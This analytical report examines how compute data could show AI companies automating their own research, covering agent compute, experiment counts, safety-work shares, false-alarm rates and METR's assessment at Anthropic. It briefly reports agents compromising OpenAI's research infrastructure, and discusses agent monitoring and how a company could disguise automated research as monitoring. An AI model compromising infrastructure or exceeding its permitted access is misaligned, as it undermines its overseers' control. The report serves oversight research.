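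Running time and spending are also poor measures of how much of the work was useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have inflated the success rates if those tasks were more often failures. Agents also use compute when they fail, so a company's agent compute could surge because its staff were giving agents harder tasks and correcting the results more often.

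OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish large numbers, and it repeated the 3.1 figure in a piece for customers about how much more work is worth doing as models improve. No outsider has checked the figures. They come with more detail on method than most company claims, though, and some of that detail, such as the number of interventions, is unflattering to the product.

Elsewhere in the September post, OpenAI used a better unit, the number of chips allocated. On 7 August it restricted the use of Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of possible dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips it allocated to training models of Astra's class by repeated practice fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to training other models this way rose by 17.2%. OpenAI can evidently track chips by type of work and class of model week to week, so it could presumably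 report its agents' chip use in the same way.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its figures on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that proposes regular reporting on how much AI R&D the AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

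The number of agents alone doesn't give a reliable estimate of their compute use. At $22.50 an hour each, 30,000 agents would use about $16 million of compute a day, or nearly $6 billion a year. But the $22.50 figure comes from a single project and may include the cost of experiments, and many of the agents may have been waiting for something at any given moment. Activity data don't settle how much compute the agents used. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds. In that time a model could write several pages of reasoning, which keeps chips busy, or wait for a program to finish, which uses almost none of the model's compute.

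Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D is based on ratings of tasks. Anthropic rated tasks from internal work records, including Slack messages, on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. Anthropic calls AL4 "leads", and the share at that level was below 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

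Even if the ratings are accurate, they could change quickly without any change in compute. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. So about two-thirds of Anthropic's R&D was one level short of "leads", and a modest improvement in Claude could raise much of it to that level within months. The share of work rated "leads" could then level off near 100% while agent compute kept growing.

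AI also changes which tasks a company does. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores this. In an example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error in April 2026, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. If nobody would otherwise have done this work, it raises the AI-led share without replacing any human work.

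Anthropic reported that, during one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven AI R&D. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must have measured or estimated how much compute its AI-driven research used, but it did not publish that amount.

The two percentages still limit how large the missing number can be. The safety work inside AI-driven R&D cannot exceed all the safety work, so 12% of the AI-driven compute can be at most 6% of the total. AI-driven R&D therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, or up to 57% allowing for rounding. The actual share could be far lower if people directed much of the safety work themselves, which the calculation doesn't measure. It is also unclear whether "AI-driven" compute means only the chips running agents or also the experiments that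 agents launched. In the simple model of the previous section, a limit of one half rules out very little.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have provided a useful outside check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusions about it.

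## Measuring experiment volume

Companies publish even less about their experiments than about their agents. OpenAI has released a trend in how many experiments its researchers run, but its September report did not define an experiment. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses little Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not released anything as detailed as OpenAI's.

### What counts as one experiment

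Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a new training method beats the old one. The agent tries both methods at ten learning rates (the learning rate sets how much a model changes at each training step). Two of the twenty jobs crash, and the agent restarts them. The company could report this work as 22 experiments if it counts launches, 20 if it counts combinations of settings, or one if it counts research questions.

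The most practical choice is probably to count each training job with one set of settings as one run, and to treat a restart after a crash as part of the same run. The company should also record which question each run was meant to answer.

Runs that use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from repeated practice attempts, need a further rule because much of their compute goes to the attempts, which are inference. If the company counts the attempts under both internal inference and experiments, it counts the same compute twice. It would do better to count the whole run as an experiment and leave the attempts out of the inference total.

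A company may not know which run is the final training run until it decides to release the model. If it trains a large model and then abandons it, the run counts as an experiment, and experiment compute appears to jump in a quarter when researchers did nothing new. The company can avoid this by labelling each run by its purpose when the run starts and keeping that label even if it abandons the model.

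Three measures then describe the volume of experiments: the number of runs started, the number per active researcher (someone who started at least one run in the period), and the average compute per run. They fit together as

experiment compute = active researchers × runs per active researcher × compute per run

If 50 researchers each start two runs in January, averaging 350 chip-hours per run, their experiments use 35,000 chip-hours. If the same researchers each start six runs in June, averaging about 117 chip-hours per run, the number of runs triples but experiment compute stays about the same.

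### Three ways to triple the number of runs

The implications for research depend on why the runs got smaller. Suppose January's 100 runs were 95 small ones of 100 chip-hours each and 5 large ones of 5,100 each. At least three changes could produce 300 runs in June with the same total chip-hours.

| Month and change | Small runs | Large runs | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 95 at 100 chip-hours | 5 at 5,100 | 35,000 |
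| June, if better software cuts the compute each run needs by two-thirds | 285 at 33 | 15 at 1,700 | 35,000 |
| June, if the company swaps large runs for small ones | 299 at 100 | 1 at 5,100 | 35,000 |
| June, if agents split every run into three jobs | 285 at 33 | 15 at 1,700 | 35,000 |

With better software, the company actually tests three times as many ideas on the same chips. Its research would speed up less than threefold if something else, such as deciding what to test, was also slowing it down.

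In the swap, the company gives up four of its five large runs to make room for 204 small ones. This is worthwhile if results from small models reliably predict results from large ones. If they don't, the company will have many more promising ideas but only one large run, instead of five, to test whether an idea works near full size. Research would then slow down even though the number of runs had tripled.

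When agents split jobs into smaller runs, the research doesn't change, but the log has the same numbers as when better software makes every run use less compute. The record needs to include which runs belong to the same question, because that is the only way to tell the two cases apart.

The number of runs can also fall while research speeds up, if agents get better at picking the runs worth doing. So a rising count alone is weak evidence of acceleration. A company could make the count more useful by reporting runs in size bands, for example how many used at least a tenth of the compute that went into its largest model. Size bands would make the swap in the table visible.

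### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

The best public baseline is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, before OpenAI's researchers relied much on agents. Epoch started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. The total is nearly $7 billion, including about $5 billion for R&D.

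Epoch's follow-up, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of R&D compute spending. This is a loose estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the R&D total, so the finding that final runs took a minority of it looks fairly safe.

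The investor figures probably also explain why estimates of OpenAI's experiment compute ranged from a third of its training compute to nine times that amount. The lower estimate matches the reported $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. The higher one counts only the final runs of released models as training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated research from training, so Epoch added the two together.

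The other 90% also includes more than experiments. Denain and Wu count synthetic data generation in it, along with trial runs of various sizes and the training of models that were never released. Experiments therefore used at most 90% of R&D compute, and nobody has published a way to divide that share further.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo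 models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, a company could run fewer experiments because it had started copying a rival, and someone watching its records might wrongly conclude that its agents had become more efficient.

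All of these figures measure spending, which covers chip time whether or not the chips are busy. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through crashes, debugging and waiting between jobs. Agents could reduce that waste without changing the research plan. If an agent restarts a failed run at 2 a.m., and a person would not have noticed the failure until 9 a.m., the company gets seven more hours of work from the same rented chips. It then gets more computing done with no increase in its spending on experiments.

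### OpenAI's count of experiments

OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 as Codex use grew, and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI also noted that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, which could explain the rise without any help from agents. The record alone does not show a surge, because a series that grows slowly and steadily also reaches a new high every month.

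Dividing by active experimenters is also a problem because the result can fall while the total rises. Suppose 100 people run 20 experiments each in a month, 2,000 in all. Then agents make experiments easy enough for another 100 staff to run 8 each. The total rises 40%, to 2,800, but the published measure, experiments per active experimenter, falls 30%, from 20 to 14. If occasional users stop and only the busiest remain, the measure can rise while the total falls. OpenAI's measure would be much easier to interpret if the total were published with it.

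Since August the trend may have weakened. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read the chart in OpenAI's November report as showing that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. Meanwhile, Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the researchers' use of agents has recently been doubling at about that rate. The evidence that experiments levelled out is one forum user's reading of a chart, and it doesn't show how big the experiments were.

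If the reading is right, researchers may have run out of chips for more experiments, as the theory of a research bottleneck would predict, they may have moved to fewer, larger runs, or agents may be doing work that doesn't lead to more runs. Agents seem better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

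A survey in the same report gives slight evidence of a chip shortage. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. They seem to consider these losses about equally bad, which suggests that compute is scarcer than staff. But the trades were hypothetical, so nobody had to accept the losses they chose.

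### When OpenAI restricted Astra

An observer who tracks chip allocations for only one model can mistake other work for research into better models. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service where its training jobs ran. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and compute for RL training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work around them. From then until 6 August, most of the chips in RL runs on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

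Astra itself was then restricted on 7 August. OpenAI says that over the next week Astra's chip use fell by 59.2% and other models' chip use rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

The split of chips between Astra and the other models follows from these percentages. If the other models had k times as many chips as Astra before the restriction, then 0.172k = 0.85 × 0.592, so k is about 2.9. Astra therefore had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads before 7 August and about a tenth a week later. The total fell by about 2%.

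Research neither collapsed nor surged, because OpenAI's researchers mostly found other uses for the chips. An observer who tracked only Astra would have wrongly inferred a collapse, and one who tracked only the other models would have wrongly inferred a surge. The company expects compute to shift in the same way when future controls block one use, because it is "valuable and flexible." A warning system that covers only the most capable model would be especially easy to mislead, since a company is most likely to restrict that model.

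An observer needs both total compute use and its split by model. In one week, OpenAI moved more than half of its Astra chips to other models, but the total fell by only 2%. That move matters to anyone worried about what the most capable model is being used to develop. The total also has to cover every kind of work. OpenAI's analysis included only certain RL workloads, so it can't show whether the chips behind the 2% drop stood idle or went to other kinds of training or to running agents.

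### Who designed the run

None of these numbers shows whether people or agents decided what to test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide for companies that have to report on the risks of their unreleased models, suggests reporting how much compute goes to experiments "designed and coded by humans versus AI models". This is one item in a long list of possible evidence, and the guide doesn't define either term. For a similar measure, the share of software tasks that a model can complete, it acknowledges that nobody has settled how much human oversight the work can have and still count as autonomous.

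The proposal improves on counting runs because it weights each run by its compute. In the June when the company swapped large runs for small ones, a person might have designed the one large run and agents the other 299. Agents would then have designed 99.7% of the runs, but those runs would have used only 85% of the compute. The proposal also counts the compute that each design decision commits, which token counts miss.

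Most runs probably mix human and AI work. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models had helped to carry them out. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Very little of this work would count as AI if AI had to both design and code the run, but nearly all of it might if either were enough. Depending on the definition, a company could truthfully report 5% or 95% for the same month.

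So a company should label separately whether people or agents designed each run and whether people or agents coded it, which gives four groups. Most of OpenAI's compute would probably go to runs that people designed and agents coded. A shift toward runs that agents both designed and coded would be worth noticing, especially among the large runs, because it would mean that agents had begun to decide how the company uses its scarcest resource.

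Coding is easier to label than design, since the system that stores the company's code can record whether a person or an agent wrote each change. Design often leaves no such record. Suppose a researcher types "find out why the model gets worse on long documents", and the agent proposes 40 runs. The researcher would probably call this her own project, and she did choose the question, but the agent designed the experiments. The company could settle such cases by saving the settings the agent first proposed, comparing them with the settings that ran, and crediting the agent with the design if a person changed nothing important. Who chose the question would need a third label, because a person who still chooses every question has kept a good deal of control.

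The rule can mislabel runs. A researcher who has already discussed an idea with the agent for an hour may get her own design back as its "first proposal", and a tired researcher may approve 40 runs without reading them, which looks the same in the log as agreeing with them. The company would have to check the labels by hand. Each month, it could draw a random sample of runs, with larger runs more likely to be chosen. Someone outside the team would then read the conversations behind those runs and label them again without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels often disagree, the published split is too unreliable to use as a warning.

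## Telling automation apart from company growth

If an AI company reports a 6.6-fold rise in internal inference over a year, part of that rise probably comes from the company's growth. The table shows how to separate that part, using an invented company. One unit is 1% of the compute the company used in the first year.

| Use | First year | Second year | Growth | Share of total, first year | Share of total, second year |
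|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer use | 40 | 88 | 2.2-fold | 40% | 40% |
| Internal inference | 5 | 33 | 6.6-fold | 5% | 15% |
| Experiments | 35 | 66 | 1.9-fold | 35% | 30% |
| Final training | 20 | 33 | 1.7-fold | 20% | 15% |
| Total | 100 | 220 | 2.2-fold | 100% | 100% |

If internal inference had only grown as fast as the company's total compute, which rose 2.2-fold, it would have gone from 5 units to 11. It reached 33, a 6.6-fold rise, because its share of the total also tripled. The extra 22 units came from other research work, with experiments and final training each getting 11 units fewer than they would have at their old shares. Customers' share stayed at 40%.

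Company-wide growth therefore accounts for the factor of 2.2 but not the factor of 3. Automation is one of several possible causes of the threefold increase.

### Compute distribution and capital share

Chan and colleagues propose two measures that could help tell automation apart from company growth. One is the distribution of compute, for which a company would record how many operations it uses for each of seven activities: pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. They suggest that one classifier could label jobs as staff submit them to the chips and another could label the logs of internal agents.

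Their ratio of internal to external inference rises from 12.5% to 37.5% for the company in the table. This is the same threefold rise as before, because customer use happened to grow exactly as fast as the company. The ratio works as a rough control because new chips, better chips and cheaper ways of running models tend to help customers and staff alike, so they should leave it roughly unchanged.

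Chan and colleagues give three reasons for caution. A breakthrough in efficiency can reduce the compute an activity needs. The split between internal and external use may depend heavily on the market and on what investors want. Companies also organise their research differently and may classify the same work differently, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Classification errors matter within a single company too, because internal inference starts small. If the classifier had mistaken 5% of experiment compute for agent use in the first year, it would have added 1.75 units to the true 5, an error of 35%.

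The capital share measures money instead of operations:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending (labour, compute and other costs) × 100

As AI takes over work that people used to do, a company should spend relatively more on chips and less on wages. Companies already track this spending for their budgets and taxes, so Chan and colleagues rate the measure as easier to collect than the distribution of compute, and less commercially sensitive. But they note that the share spent on chips can also rise because of larger training runs, a change in the price of compute, or waste.

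The capital share can also fail to rise when it should. Suppose each unit of compute in the table costs $10 million, and the company's researchers cost $200 million in the first year and $400 million in the second. R&D compute, which is everything except customer use, grows from 60 units to 132. The capital share rises only from 75% to about 77%, too small a change to notice, even though internal inference's share of the chips triples. If the price of compute had also dropped by 30%, the capital share would have fallen to 70%.

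The capital share is a poor warning sign at a company that already spends most of its research money on chips. It is more useful alongside data on how the company distributes its compute. Chan and colleagues point out that the two together can show whether extra spending went to inference or training.

### Other causes of a surge

Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* (2026) estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A company that kept its share of that capacity and never changed how it divided its chips would more than triple its agents' compute every year. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's. An alarm that goes off when internal compute triples in a year would therefore go off nearly every year.

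Looking at shares of compute instead of totals removes most of the effect of company growth, but chips arriving in batches can still distort the shares. When a new data centre opens, customers may take months to arrive and the next final training run may still be in planning, but staff can start more agents immediately. The agents' share jumps, then falls back when the training run begins. The same thing happens when a run ends and frees its chips. An observer should therefore compare the same point in two training cycles instead of two consecutive months.

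Hiring also raises internal compute use, and dividing by headcount corrects for this if each researcher keeps using the same amount. But it can overcorrect, because a company might hire more researchers precisely because its agents have improved. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since AI makes each person more productive.

Cheaper inference is harder to account for because it can push compute either way. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's Luke Emberson. If the compute needed per task halves and staff give agents three times as many tasks, agent compute rises by half. If staff give them only one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter. When compute rises, the additional tasks are ones that staff did not think worth doing at the old cost, so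 they probably add less to research than the increase in compute suggests.

A surge may also come from product testing. AI companies sell coding agents, and their engineers test each new version by using it for their own work. In the weeks before a launch, a company might ask all its staff to use the new agent as much as possible. The log would correctly record research agents, but staff would be running many of them to find faults in the product. Launch dates eventually become public, and a surge that ends soon after a launch was probably a test.

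Weak customer demand distorts the internal–external comparison more than any other cause, because it can lower customer use and raise internal use at the same time. If customers in the second year had wanted 66 units instead of 88, managers might have given the spare 22 to internal agents rather than leave the chips idle. Internal inference would then be 55 units, or 83% of customer use, more than double the 37.5% in the table. Poor sales would have caused the rise, with no improvement in the agents. Prices, revenue and records of idle chips help to detect this. A surge deserves more attention if customers are waiting for capacity, because the company is then not just using up spare chips.

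### When the extra compute is safety monitoring

Safety monitoring, another kind of internal inference, can also cause a surge. Mint reports that every action by Anthropic's agents goes through a monitor before it takes effect, and that a separate system reviews the records later. A company that tightens its monitoring can greatly increase its internal inference without running more research agents.

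Suppose two companies both have the numbers in the table, and research agents used all 5 units of internal inference at each company in the first year. In the second year, Company A uses all 33 units for research agents. Company B has a security scare and starts checking every agent's work with a large model, which takes 22 of its 33 units.

| Second year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal inference | 33 | 33 |
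| Safety monitoring | 0 | 22 |
| Research agents | 33 | 11 |
| Growth in research agents | 6.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Research agents as a share of all compute | 15% | 5% |
| Internal inference as a share of customer use | 37.5% | 37.5% |

In company B, research agents grew exactly as fast as the company, so the surge is not evidence of automation. But the internal–external comparison gives the same result for both companies, and so does the capital share if both pay the same wages and count monitoring as R&D. Chan and colleagues' list of activities has no separate entry for monitoring, and its examples of internal inference are coding and research agents. A company could therefore leave monitoring out by following the examples strictly, or include it by taking "internal inference" literally.

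Anthropic has argued for tracking compute partly on the ground that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is true of the amount of compute. An inspector could confirm that both companies ran 33 units of inference, but would have to look at what the models were doing to learn that company B's models were reading logs.

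### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Press coverage has suggested that safety monitoring takes a large part of Anthropic's compute. Scripps News reported a share of between 6% and 12%, depending on the task, and *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg article by Ghaffary, gave nearly the same account.

Both accounts misdescribe Anthropic's July figures for safety work. The Reuters version, Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, confirms that safety work took 6% of all the compute for AI research and 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. The two figures are therefore not the ends of a range, and neither is a share of the company's total compute, which also includes serving customers. They don't measure monitoring either. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026)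 lists alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation as examples of the safety work.

Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today adds the caveat that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on human expertise. Anthropic has not published how much compute it uses to monitor its agents.

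The 6% still helps to judge how realistic company B is. Its monitoring takes 22 of its 132 units of R&D compute, or 17%, which is nearly three times Anthropic's share for all safety work. If company B had used 6% of its R&D compute for monitoring, or about 8 units, it would have had 25 left for research agents. The agents' share of all compute would then have more than doubled, from 5% to 11%, so monitoring would explain only part of the surge. However, this assumes that a company counts the live checking of agents as safety work. If it counts checking as part of ordinary operations, the 6% doesn't limit how much compute monitoring could take.

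*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), a proposal to slow AI development by limiting compute, shows how companies could label their compute use in more detail. Its hypothetical company disclosure has separate lines for safeguard classifiers (4%) and idle chips (7%), which would help with two of the causes above. But 64% of the compute is on a single line, capabilities R&D, which presumably combines agents, experiments and training. A company could triple its agents' share within that line without changing the disclosure. A single line is enough for Larsen and Dean's goal of moving compute out of capabilities research altogether.

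Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave capabilities work uncounted. This makes sense for a limit, since companies would look for ways around it. But a warning system that classified unclear cases the same way would count some of company B's monitors as research agents and raise a false alarm.

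### A real surge

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows a much larger surge than the invented one. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of the company's internal Claude use, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it passed monthly staff costs, excluding stock compensation. At a steady rate, that rise would mean doubling about once a month.

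Growth in staff and sales is far too small to explain this. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold in the 21 months to the end of September 2026, and its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold over about the same time. At steady rates, staff would have a little less than doubled in eight months, and revenue would have risen five- or sixfold. Even if nearly all the revenue growth had come in those eight months, internal use would still have grown about three times as much as revenue.

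Much of the surge probably reflects a low starting point. A company can't increase one use of its chips 250-fold unless that use was tiny at the start. For example, if Anthropic's total compute had tripled over the period, and the value of internal use had risen in step with the compute behind it, internal use could have taken at most 1.2% of the total in January. The surge would then largely reflect staff adopting a tool they had hardly used before, which can happen only once. Emberson's estimate that agent use at OpenAI is doubling monthly may partly reflect the same kind of adoption.

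Rai's account also leaves unclear what the compute was used for. Anthropic says that staff use Claude to run experiments, produce training data, automate evaluations and safety audits, and write code, and that its sales and operations teams use agents too. The filing is therefore good evidence that internal use grew faster than the company, but much weaker evidence of how much of the increase went to research. All of these numbers are Anthropic's own, and they appear in a document meant to attract investors, which gives the company a strong incentive to describe its internal spending as productive.

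### What one warning is worth

Even a careful observer will sometimes mistake one of these causes for automation. How much these mistakes matter depends on how common acceleration is. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose an observer checks a company's internal compute 1,000 times, and research is accelerating on 100 of those occasions. If the alarm goes off in 70% of those 100 cases and 20% of the other 900, it gives 70 correct warnings and 180 false ones. That means 70 of the 250 warnings, or 28%, are correct.

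| Evidence | Acceleration | No acceleration | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One warning | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Two independent warnings | 49 | 36 | 58% |
| Two warnings that often share a false cause | 49 | 108 | 31% |
| Two warnings that always agree | 70 | 180 | 28% |

If a second signal has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first signal's, it would confirm 70% of the 70 correct warnings and 20% of the 180 false ones. That leaves 49 correct warnings and 36 false ones, which raises the share of warnings that are correct from 28% to 58%.

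Most pairs of compute signals are not independent in this way. Agent compute and the number of experiments both rise when a large delivery of chips arrives, so a delivery that causes a false alarm in one is likely to cause one in the other. The fourth row assumes that the second signal repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms instead of 20%. The chance of acceleration then reaches only 31%, so the second warning adds almost nothing.

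Watching two companies may not be enough to tell automation apart from company growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and expects that the leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world's factories make. If both companies' internal compute surged in the same quarter, the cause could be a rise in chip production rather than automation.

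A second signal is more useful if its weaknesses differ from those of the first, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures. Two on their list, staff surveys and tests of how well models do research tasks, do not rise automatically when a company buys chips. The capital share would be less useful alongside a measure of agent compute, because a large chip purchase can raise both.

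Ruling out other causes is at least as useful as a second signal. If checking for new data centres, launches, weak sales and monitoring cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% without losing any correct warnings, a single warning would be right 61% of the time. Without such checks, an observer who looked every month, with an independent 20% chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing unusual happened.

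The prior probability of acceleration matters as much as the reliability of the warning. Someone who already thinks acceleration is 50% likely should be 78% confident after the same single warning. Two people who agree on how reliable the warning is can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same surge calls for action.

### Accelerations that raise no alarm

With a 70% detection rate, the alarm misses 30 of the 100 real accelerations. If there is no alarm, the chance of acceleration falls from 10% to 4%, which is reassuring but does not rule it out.

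A better agent may need less compute. Company A's research agents used 33 units in the second year. If a new model could do exactly the same work with a third of the compute, they would use 11 units, or 5% of the total, the same as the research agents in company B. Company A would have automated as much as before, but its records would show only ordinary growth. Where experiments are the bottleneck, the agents' share of compute can fall as the agents improve.

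AI development may already be accelerating largely for reasons other than growth in compute. In thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI R&D appears to come from gains in compute efficiency rather than the absolute amount of compute. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR did not think growth in computing capacity explained Anthropic's recent speed-up.

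The remedy is to track efficiency as well. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a given score, including on tests of AI research. In the example, a 2.2-fold rise in agent compute and a threefold gain in efficiency together mean 6.6 times as much agent work, the same as in company A before the new model arrived. However, this measure doesn't show whether the best achievable score has improved, and the efficiency gains might come from more compute in training rather than from anything the agents discovered.

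Weak sales can raise the ratio of internal inference to customer use without any increase in automation, and strong sales can hide automation by keeping that ratio flat. If customer use in the table had also grown 6.6-fold, from 40 units to 264, internal inference would still be 12.5% of customer use. A company with fast-growing sales could therefore hand over most of its research to agents without the ratio changing. An observer who also looked at agent compute per researcher would be less likely to miss the shift.

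A company could also hide a surge on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and Westover and Sheffield want definitions that still work when companies reframe what they do. An agent that reads the logs of failed experiments, finds the fault and restarts the run could be described as doing either monitoring or research engineering. By calling this work monitoring, a company could report its total compute accurately and still hide a surge in automated research.

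## Checking whether the signal comes before faster progress

A surge in agent compute with no other explanation is useful as a warning only if faster AI progress follows it. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, where the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 estimating how much AI had sped up the company's work. To use it, an observer has to distinguish between how much staff use agents, how much more each researcher gets done, and how fast the models improve.

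### From agent use to faster progress

Staff can use AI heavily without getting more done. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks a group of open-source developers could use AI on. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about as much. The tools have improved since then, and METR can no longer run such a trial because developers are too reluctant to work without AI.

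In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much more Anthropic's researchers were getting done. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In the standard economic model, with coding and other work weighted equally, output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

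The implied rise in research output hardly depends on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of thinking, discussion and writing, because any explanation has to match the eightfold rise in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce that much code. Their output is then 2.75 times what it was. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 3), researchers code nearly all day at only about four times the old speed, and their output is 3.07 times what it was.

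The weak point is the amount of code, because AI may write longer programs to do the same job. The 2025 trial's very rough central figure is 1.83 times as long, which would cut the rise in useful code to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps more with unimportant code than with important code, researcher output would be only 1.8 to 2.1 times the old level. Researchers also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that maps all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, which he presented as his own opinion. He noted that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

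A company whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done does not improve its models 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of R&D = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, researchers would have to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the speed of R&D. Getting 2.5 times as much done would make R&D only about 1.7 times as fast. If a company triples its compute in a year, the formula gives a 1.6-fold rise in research speed even if its agents haven't improved.

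Models can also improve faster for reasons that have little to do with agents. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an acceleration in 2024 that roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This acceleration came well before the surge in agent use inside the companies, so it would have been wrong to treat it as proof of automated research.

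### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of its opening, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic showed them measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed Anthropic staff.

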